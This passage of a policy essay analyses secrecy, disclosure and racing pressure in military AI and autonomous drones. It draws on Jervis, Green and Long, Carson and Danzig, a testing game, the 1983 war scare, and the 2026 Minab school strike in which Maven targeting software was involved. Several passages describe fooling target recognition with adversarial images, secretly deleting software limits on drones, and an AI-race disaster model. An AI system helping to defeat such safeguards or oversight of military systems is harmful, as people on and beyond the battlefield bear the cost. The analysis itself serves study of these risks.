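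The Pentagon has restricted other reviews. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that in July, for the first time in two decades, the Pentagon blocked the release of GAO's yearly assessment of the F-35 fighter by declaring the whole document controlled information.

Companies test commercial language models before release, publish some of the results and hear about further faults from users. Once an armed force connects a model to secret data on a classified network, those results no longer cover the whole system, and company staff without clearances cannot see how it fails. The military's testers can, but they usually know little about how the company trained the model. Government tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon don't show whether it will misread an intelligence report. Someone has to test the model together with its data, its instructions and the officers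 who will use it, and test it again when the company updates it.

### When states reveal what they have

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if America attacks with nuclear weapons, but it has not yet told the Americans. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to explain why secrecy makes deterrence difficult. A secret weapon can win a battle, but it cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. A country can show off a new tank because the tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but other capabilities lose their value once the enemy understands them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviets responded, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability.

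To decide whether a military capability is worth concealing, the political scientists Green and Long suggest asking how easily its owner could replace it and how easily an enemy could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command. The United States had no substitute for it, and the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it exploited, so Washington had good reason to conceal it. By contrast, the United States revealed in 1983 that it could listen to Soviet air-defence radio. It had other ways to gather such intelligence, and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to change their procedures quickly.

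Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that in peacetime, states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and the rival may struggle to respond. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* adds that in a crisis, a state may reveal a weapon instead of using force. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate another drawback of disclosure, the spread of the technology to others.

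By these criteria, armed forces will usually conceal the software that recognises targets, because an enemy that understands it may be able to fool it with paint. Although software is easier to replace than a submarine, a new version may keep the old weakness, since pictures that fool one neural network often fool others trained on similar data.

### Why autonomy is hard to prove

Analysts can count ships and missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire. An overnight update could remove that requirement without changing the drone's appearance. To know how a drone will behave, inspectors need its software, its settings and the orders that its crew has received.

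Suppose the northern state in the river example let southern inspectors examine its drones. The inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint of the software and later check that a drone was still running the same version. This check would reveal a change only if they could examine any drone at any time, including during a crisis. They also could not tell from the fingerprint what the software does. To find out, they would have to test the software itself, and with a copy they could run millions of simulated attacks to learn what causes it to make mistakes. An inspection thorough enough to reassure the south would therefore also show it how to defeat the drones.

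A demonstration would help less with an autonomous weapon than with a missile. One test flight can prove that a missile can travel 1,000 kilometres, but no number of flights can prove that a drone will never fire without approval. A worried neighbour most wants to know what a weapon will not do, which is much harder for a state to demonstrate than what the weapon can do. Holmes recommends revealing a capability while hiding its technical details, which works well for impressing a rival but poorly for reassuring one.

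Deception makes the problems caused by secrecy worse. Green and Long describe how, in the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how they worked. This may have strengthened deterrence, but a government known for such deception will find it harder to convince anyone that its drones are under control.

When the south has to guess how northern drones will react, it may underestimate or overestimate the danger. If the drones automatically attack any radar that locks on to them and southern officers do not know this, the officers may switch on a radar as a warning and lose it along with its crew. If the officers wrongly believe the drones have this rule, they may shoot the drones down first. Uncertainty may make a rival careful, as some commanders would say, if the rival can keep its distance, but it cannot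 do so on its own border.

Secrecy can also leave a government ignorant of its own weapons. Green and Long report that in American war games, even classified ones, many players learn only that the most secret capabilities exist and will work. One designer of such games called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". A minister who knows this little may enter a crisis unaware that some of her own drones return fire automatically, and so misjudge how far she can pressure an adversary without starting a fight.

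### Danzig's argument for telling rivals

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig accepts that the United States will seek better technology than its rivals, but argues that superiority alone will not make the country safe. He expects complex, opaque and novel systems to sometimes escape their owners' control through accidents, sabotage or unforeseen interactions. Superior weapons may deter an enemy from attacking, but they cannot deter accidents, because nobody chooses to have one.

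New technology also spreads, often to states that spend less on safety. As more forces acquire complex systems, those systems can interact in more ways, and an accident in one country can harm another. Danzig concludes that America's pursuit of superiority will probably increase these risks, and that nobody can reliably estimate them. He therefore wants armed forces to plan for failure and design systems that limit the damage. He also wants the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents, through agreed reporting, shared controls and joint emergency plans.

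Sharing such knowledge with rivals conflicts with the usual case for secrecy, in which anything that helps a rival's weapons work better is a loss. The conflict is smaller for some kinds of knowledge. A method for making a drone land when it loses contact can prevent an accident without helping its owner win a battle, while a list of the pictures that confuse its target recognition could prevent accidents and also help its owner win. Danzig's argument establishes that military superiority leaves a danger in place. But if the risks really are impossible to estimate, he cannot show that sharing would reduce them enough to justify the military advantage lost.

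Governments can follow some of his advice without an agreement with a rival. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), an interview with him, reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny used for new programmes when he directed IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm. One question was how foreign intelligence might misinterpret the programme, and how to reduce that risk. Officials can consider this before they reveal anything, and may find that a harmless test could look to another country like preparation for an attack.

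### After an accident

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Moscow at first denied knowing what had happened, then said the airliner had been spying. Soviet divers secretly recovered the flight recorders, which became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Washington exposed the Soviet denials by releasing the radio intercepts that Green and Long discuss. It also presented the attack as the knowing murder of civilians, although its own intelligence analysts soon thought the Soviets had probably mistaken the airliner for a spy plane. The affair added to the distrust that preceded the war scare that November.

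The case shows that a statement is weak evidence when each side chooses what to release. Suppose that after the strike on its soldiers the south thinks a malfunction and a deliberate attack equally likely, and the north says that its drone malfunctioned. An innocent government would say this, but a guilty one might too, perhaps eight times in ten. On these invented figures, the statement raises the chance of a malfunction only from 50 to 56 per cent. If the north hands over flight records that a guilty government could fake only one time in ten, the chance rises to 91 per cent.

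Records that good may not exist. The north could have edited a drone's log, and handing over the drone's software would expose its weaknesses. Even the north may not know the cause because, as UNIDIR notes, a failed system may keep working, but very differently. If someone has fed the drone false coordinates, it may fly normally to the wrong place.

Secrecy also prevents other crews from learning from accidents and near misses. Sagan found that American nuclear units had hidden near misses to protect their reputations. Investigators can also leave a fault hidden, even if they withhold nothing, by asking too narrow a question. *Machine Failing* recounts that the US Navy first blamed the crew of the John S. McCain for its collision, reasoning that the software had met its specifications. Later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Other crews with the same controls would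 have learned little from the first explanation except to be more careful.

How much the public learns depends largely on the force involved. Britain published its findings on the Tornado, and the US Navy released a heavily redacted report on the Gettysburg. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike.

### When silence prevents a fight

The political scientist Austin Carson gives the strongest reason to doubt that openness always helps. In *Secret Wars* (2018), he asks why governments often stay silent when they discover a rival's covert military action. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. American intelligence knew, partly from hearing Russian on the radio, but the US government did not tell the public.

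Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. If Washington had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, voters and allies would have demanded a response, and Moscow would have found it harder to withdraw without humiliation. By jointly keeping the secret from everyone else, the two governments also showed each other that they did not want a larger war.

Secrecy could also keep an accident from escalating. If the northern drone killed four soldiers at a remote crossing, the south could attribute the deaths to an old mine while the north quietly grounded its drones and paid compensation. If the south instead published a video of the strike, its government might feel compelled to retaliate even if it believed that the drone had malfunctioned.

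But Carson mainly studies interventions that leaders chose and that their rivals understood. In Korea, Washington knew who was flying and could see that Moscow was trying to limit its involvement. After a drone strike, the south may not know whether the strike was a fault or the start of an invasion, and silence from the north will not help it decide. For Carson's mechanism to prevent a fight, the north has to be open with the southern government while both keep the matter from the public. The north can do this with a private hotline message, provided it arrives before the south fires back.

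Silence should therefore work best after a single incident in a remote place, when both governments understand what happened and neither wants to fight. It will work badly where witnesses have phones and journalists can buy satellite pictures, because a failed cover-up makes a real malfunction look like a crime. An early public admission, with evidence, is probably safer there, though neither approach will restrain leaders who want an excuse for war.

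Carson's argument gives little reason for secrecy before an accident, because there is no public anger to contain. Secrecy during development protects a system from enemies, and this should outweigh the case for disclosure when a flaw would be easy to exploit and hard to repair. Even then, cleared testers and other units with the same software need to know about the flaw. In deployment, a state will often gain more by explaining when its weapons fire than how they recognise targets, since a neighbour needs to know the firing rules to avoid being fired on. But an enemy can also exploit these rules. If the north announces that its drones never attack within a kilometre of a hospital, the south may place artillery beside one.

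The harm from hiding an accident also depends on how many drones share the fault. A broken part in one drone may never fail again, so little is lost if the two governments hide the accident, but a software fault may be present in a thousand drones, including those of allies who have not heard about it. If a second drone then kills more soldiers, the north will have to tell the public that this has happened before and that both governments misled them the first time.

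## The security dilemma and the pressure to deploy early

A government that expects its rival to field a similar weapon next year may decide that it has no time for thorough testing. This can happen even if neither side wants a war and both would prefer that everyone tested properly, because neither can be sure that the other will wait.

### Jervis's argument

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority above states can make them keep their promises, so each has to provide for its own safety, and what makes one state safer often makes others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and overseas trade, whatever Britain intended.

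Jervis illustrates the problem with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each prefers a share of the stag to anything else. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who suspects that someone will leave has a reason to leave first, and if he says so, he gives the others the same reason.

The fear is strongest in those with the most to lose from being wrong. In the stag hunt, a starving hunter may take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could tolerate minor trouble on the Continent because the sea gave it time to respond once an enemy had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and lacked that time, so it claimed a right to interfere in their affairs early.

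Governments may also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author concluded that Britain should build a line after considering what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did.

### Attack, defence and autonomous weapons

The severity of the security dilemma varies by place and period. Jervis argued that it depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

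Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. The balance between attack and defence affects both arms purchases and crises. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attacking forces, each side can answer the other's purchases with smaller ones, and the arms race subsides. If a force does better by waiting for the enemy than by striking first, neither side has a military reason to start shooting in a crisis.

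Drones can help attackers or defenders. Along the front in Ukraine, they watch and attack almost anything that moves, which makes advancing dangerous for both armies. Far from the front, they can favour the attacker. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from lorries inside Russia and hit bombers parked on several airfields. Jervis pointed out that a state has to use its weapons early if an enemy can easily destroy them in their bases, so a crisis would be more dangerous if two rivals had air bases within drone range of each other. More autonomy could help either attack or defence. A drone that needs no radio link can get past the jamming that many defenders rely on, but automatic guns may also shoot down more drones than human gunners could.

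Generals can also misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914, most expected a quick attack to decide the next war, and that belief was enough to make both sides hurry to move first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

When weapons for attack and defence look different, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning by the weapons it buys. But few weapons are clearly for one or the other. For example, anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its advance. Jervis thought that immobility was the clearest sign of a defensive weapon, and that weapons that depend on surprise were almost always for attack.

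By that standard, an automatic gun bolted to a barracks roof is defensive, but many drones are ambiguous. Suppose the northern state in the river example programs its drones never to cross the river. While the rule is in place, the drones threaten the south no more than a line of forts would, but the north could delete the rule without the south knowing. A physical limit, such as a battery that runs flat after five kilometres, would reassure the south more than a software rule.

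Together, the two questions produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: states arm quickly and may strike first | Purchases alarm the neighbour, but a modest defence restores its safety |
| **Weapons look different** | Aggression can pay, but preparations for it give warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening others |

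Most autonomous weapons belong in the top row because so much depends on software. The column depends on where the weapons are. A trench line in open country probably belongs in the right column, and two exposed air bases probably belong in the left.

### A game of testing

Jervis wrote about the weapons that states acquire, but his reasoning also applies to how long they test them. Suppose the north and the south have each developed an autonomous drone. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test it fully or deploy it early. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the north and then for the south:

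| | South tests | South deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **North tests** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **North deploys early** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the north's estimate of the chance that the south will test. Testing gives the north an average of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Early deployment gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Testing is better only if 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above 50 per cent. Both governments would most like both sides to test, but the north will rush if it thinks the south is more likely to rush than to test. The south reasons the same way about the north, so a minister's speech about winning a race could change what both do, even if no weapon has changed.

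The threshold depends on how much a state would suffer by testing alone. If testing alone is worth 0 to the north instead of 1, perhaps because the south could use its head start to win a war, the north should test only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the south will too. If it is worth 1.5, one-third is enough. Austria and Britain differed in the same way, in how much each would suffer if it alone showed restraint.

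Now suppose a head start is more valuable, so a state that deploys early alone gets 5. Early deployment then gives the north 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is one point more than testing gives it, whatever p is. Both states deploy early and get 2 each, although they would each have got 4 if both had tested. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and trust alone does not solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will test still gains by deploying early.

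Facing the same choice repeatedly can discourage states from rushing. Suppose the two states choose whether to test each new generation of drones, and each tests only if the other has tested every previous generation. A state that rushes once gains one point in that round, since it gets 5 instead of 4, but loses two points in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 4. If the chance of another round is always above one in three, each state does better by testing. But each must be able to find out whether the other tested, and secrecy often prevents that.

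Which version of the game is more realistic depends on the weapon. In Ukraine, each side often copies or counters the other's new drones within months, so a head start soon loses most of its value. A weapon that might destroy a rival's forces in one night would be worth rushing to deploy, even if its owner believed the rival was still testing.

### The race to the precipice

Real governments can also cut testing a little at a time. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which competitors choose how much safety to give up. They wrote about teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, but thought the model could apply to other technology races with a large prize for finishing first.

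Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

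A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but it also runs more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, these effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams. If that comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With µ set at 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

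| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

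The race is safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will give up safety to stay ahead. In the CSIS crisis experiment, by contrast, players who had to guess how much their rival relied on AI wanted both sides to understand each other's capabilities, and expected this to make the crisis more stable.

Both views may be right, because the players dealt with forces already in service, while the model covers the race to build them. The kind of information also matters, since news that a rival's drones are nearly as good as one's own encourages haste, whereas proof that the rival is still testing them makes it safer to wait. Governments that want to slow a race should therefore try to show each other their testing without revealing how well their weapons perform, although the two are hard to separate.

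The model fits weapons imperfectly. It assumes that a team that comes second loses everything, but an army that fields its drones six months late still has drones, so it has less reason to race. On the other hand, the model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, while a drone that attacks the wrong soldiers may at first harm only the other side, which gives its owner less reason to be careful.

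### What governments say and do

In a Pentagon memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins". He considers moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", but does not explain whether "alignment" means that software does what its users intend or that the offices involved agree with one another.

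Hegseth's memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A new board, meeting monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. A departmental directive, not a statute, requires the senior review of new autonomous weapons, so the board might be able to waive it, though the memorandum does not mention that review. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of public release. He requires monthly figures on the speed of deployment but none on errors or accidents. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports a speech in which Hegseth said that the department now treated barriers in areas including testing as "operational risks".

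Hegseth's reasoning resembles that of the railway memorandum of 1903. He weighs moving fast against falling behind, and doesn't consider that both sides might move slowly. He also writes that the United States already leads its adversaries, which would normally suggest that it can wait safely. Americans had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets built the bomb first. Hegseth could answer that a lead in AI disappears faster than a lead in bombs.

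His plan for constant field trials, with feedback from troops within days, is a better argument. It resembles the method that worked for Kessel Run, the US Air Force software unit. Troops may well find common faults sooner than testers on a range would, but they are unlikely to find a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours until it has done some harm.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have some of the powers of a separate armed service. The command needs legislation from Congress, and its target start date is 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will try out ways to connect troops directly with engineers and entrepreneurs. Each armed service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries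 discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command* reports that Hegseth had earlier told Congress about a smaller command within an existing one.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, promises in *Autonomous Warfare* to "overwhelm the adversary with unmanned mass". A planner in Beijing could not tell from this whether the drones were meant to stop an invasion of Taiwan or to attack China.

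In March 2026, a witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Russia had created "a fundamentally new command structure" to field autonomous systems quickly, and that it had sped up attacks on Ukrainian artillery and supplies. The United States announced its own command about six months later. The timing fits both the security dilemma and ordinary learning from a war. Hegseth presented the command as a lesson from Ukraine, which had set up a separate drone branch in 2024.

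The Chinese government has expressed a similar fear of falling behind. In its 2019 defence white paper, it warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap, and said its forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. At a United Nations weapons conference in 2021, Chinese diplomats submitted a paper urging states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Neither document shows how thoroughly China tests its drones.

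Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, although many Americans believe such a race is under way. One of their points also applies to the competition to field drones first. Because AI is hard to count, two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and each may enter a war expecting to win.

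### The war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union's fear of a surprise attack in the early 1980s is a good historical test of these ideas. Its leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941, and the United States was now building up its forces and preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet leaders feared these missiles could reach Moscow in under ten minutes. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced an intelligence operation called RYaN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". It required Soviet officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing to strike first. In London, for example, they watched for lights burning late at the Ministry of Defence and for blood drives.

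The KGB also had a computer model for judging the danger, described in a 1990 review, declassified in 2015, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House. The model combined some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors to compare Soviet strength with American strength, which was set at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously weak at 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was about 45.

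Officials in Moscow could take a score of 45 as a sign that the United States would gain from attacking, but it was not evidence that anyone in Washington wanted to. Reports from abroad were little better as evidence. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues did not expect a war but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then mistake those reports for independent confirmation of its fears.

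The same fear affected a Soviet satellite warning system. Petrov, who rejected the system's false alarm in September 1983, later recalled that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service to match an American one.

From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. It followed large manoeuvres for which the United States had flown thousands of troops to Europe, and it included new message formats and periods of radio silence. Soviet observers had trouble telling whether NATO was rehearsing a nuclear attack or preparing one, because the two look much alike. The KGB wrongly told its stations that American bases had gone on alert. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness, and American intelligence later learned that some had orders to arm aircraft with nuclear bombs.

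Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the Western alert in response. The exercise ended on schedule. According to the advisory board, he acted on instinct, without knowing how worried Moscow was.

Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The advisory board concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a "hair trigger". Nate Jones, who collected many of the documents in *Able Archer 83* (2016), also thinks the danger was real. Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that RYaN was still at an early stage and that Soviet commanders knew NATO's exercises well. The historian Mark Kramer searched the Politburo's records and found no sign that its members feared an imminent attack that November. In May 1984, American intelligence agencies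 had also judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict.

The sceptics have the better case about the leaders' intentions, since nobody has found an order or a plan to attack. But the Politburo's records are not enough to establish what might have happened lower in the chain of command. Soviet air units did prepare, and if Perroots had recommended a matching alert, each side would have had real preparations by the other to report. Still, Moscow had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, which gave it a reason to wait. The episode is therefore good evidence that a state afraid of falling behind will misread a rival, but weak evidence that it will then attack.

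### When fear is not the reason

Jervis acknowledged that some states arm because they want to conquer. Between the world wars, Britain and France kept a defensive posture and tried not to alarm Germany. A Germany content with its borders would have been secure. But Hitler's Germany wanted to change its borders by force and looked for ways to break through defensive lines.

In the testing game, a south bent on conquest might value a head start at 5 even if the north values it at only 3. The south will then deploy early whatever the north promises. If the north knows this, it should deploy early too, because it gets 2 by doing so and only 1 if it tests while the south deploys. Ukraine is in roughly the north's position and cannot hold back every new drone until its engineers have finished testing.

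It is often hard to tell whether a rival state is aggressive or afraid. In 1799 France attacked its neighbours mainly to protect what it already held, but they still had to fight it. A government that assumes the worst will sometimes be right, but if two frightened governments both assume it, they will rush to deploy for no good reason.

Calling the competition an arms race may also be misleading. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Spending normally grew by about 4 to 5 per cent a year, but by more than 10 per cent in an arms race. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre concluded that this was much too little for an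 arms race, and that "security dilemma" was a better description.

The figures have grown since. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of an effort to triple spending on autonomous warfare. That is very fast growth, but it does not by itself meet Wallace's definition, because he measured the total military spending of both rivals and Congress does not always grant what the Pentagon requests. Still, Scharre thinks that merely believing in a race can lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

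Militaries also deploy systems early without pressure from a rival. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow that can form around the rotors during a descent. In April 2000 that airflow contributed to a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Less tension between states would not remove this kind of pressure.

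Commanders dislike weapons that fail, and armed forces often give up some performance to make equipment sturdier. The testing game can include this preference by subtracting a penalty for faults from a state's result whenever it deploys early. If the penalty is more than one point, testing is better whatever the rival does, even when a head start is worth five points. A force that fully understood how much faults would harm it might therefore not race at all.

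Commanders notice frequent faults more readily than rare ones. They will soon reject a drone that crashes on every third flight, but one that attacks the wrong side of a border once in 10,000 flights will seem reliable to its crews until it does so, and the first people it kills may be foreign soldiers. Armed forces also accept many accidents as part of their work. Scharre reports that accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces.

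## How the causes combined in two incidents of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In two incidents during the war that followed, several of the five conditions affected a single decision. On the first morning, American missiles hit a primary school that the official target record listed as a military site. That spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that a chatbot had helped to write. In both incidents, people gave the orders and software influenced what they believed. No weapon chose its own target, so the incidents are evidence about decision-support systems and only indirectly about autonomous weapons.

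### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the southern town of Minab, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's finding from satellite images that a wall appeared between the two between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The newsletter's headline goes further than the findings, which also include old intelligence and staff cuts among the causes.

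American target records still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guards facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database that the armed forces use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that nobody corrected the entry during several reviews of the building. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in it in 2020, and its automated replacement is years late.

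In late February, an order for an extensive assault left staff far less time to choose targets than in earlier wars. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Staff could have spent longer than that checking each target, because several people can check targets at once. At that rate of attack, 100 analysts working in parallel would each have had 144 minutes per target. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had also reviewed targets before the war began. No published account gives the number of people who checked targets or how long they took.

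The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school site in its recommendations for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab record.

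The missiles struck at about 10.45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles, but Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, says three hit the compound and puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264.

Counts of the dead also differ. The UN mission reported 157, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, gives at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) gives 156, Just Security at least 165 and The Philadelphia Inquirer at least 175. Figures from Iranian state media also conflict. In July, CNN quoted them as 168 children and 14 adults, but in November Press TV's *Protest performance 'Remember Minab' held in Tehran* (2026) gave 168 people in all. The best-supported minimum is 157, because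 the UN mission and Airwars agree on it and published or updated their figures months after the strike.

If the accounts of the target record are right, the strike was a miscalculation, because commanders deliberately attacked the building based on a false belief about it. It was also an accident, because they did not mean to kill schoolchildren. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The strike was not the kind of unintended escalation described in the causal claim, because the two countries were already at war.

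### Who or what failed

It is well established that the building was a school and that an American strike hit it, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Almost everything reported about the decision to attack it comes from unnamed sources, who disagree about the role software played.

CNN's sources blame senior officers for bypassing warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated calls to re-verify old intelligence.

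This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account. If staff were waiting for Maven to warn them and no warning came, they made an error of omission. If the warnings came and commanders overrode them, the commanders took a risk knowingly, and more scepticism about software would not have helped. Both accounts could be true, but of different people or different warnings. A notice that a record is old doesn't show that the building is now a school. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old. If much of the Iranian data was similar, the notice would have appeared on so many targets that commanders could have learned little from it about any one of them.

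Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports a third view, from sources who said that officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and that analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Semafor argues that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, because it can take in much more information than a human-led process. That may be true of software that searches recent images and the web for every target. Maven evidently either did not do this for Minab or missed the school when it did.

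The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and that in March officials already thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but it did not create targets directly.

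Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Software that passes on a wrong record may be working as designed, so this is a fair defence against the charge that Maven malfunctioned. But if some users expected Maven to catch bad intelligence and Palantir did not consider that its job, nobody was doing the check those users relied on.

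David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. No published finding confirms his view, but it is consistent with the Pentagon's position and with Bloomberg's description of Maven as one part of a human process.

Whoever made that decision would have added little protection if they relied on the same evidence as the software. Suppose, for illustration, that a program and an officer each miss one stale record in five. If they work from different evidence, only 4 per cent of stale records will get past both. If the officer reads the same database entry as the program, she will tend to miss the same records, and the share that gets past both will stay close to 20 per cent. Minab may have been such a case, with software and people relying on one old entry.

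Target vetting, another check in American procedure, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is optional, and The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven when it began, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone able to fill the posts.

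### The unpublished inquiry

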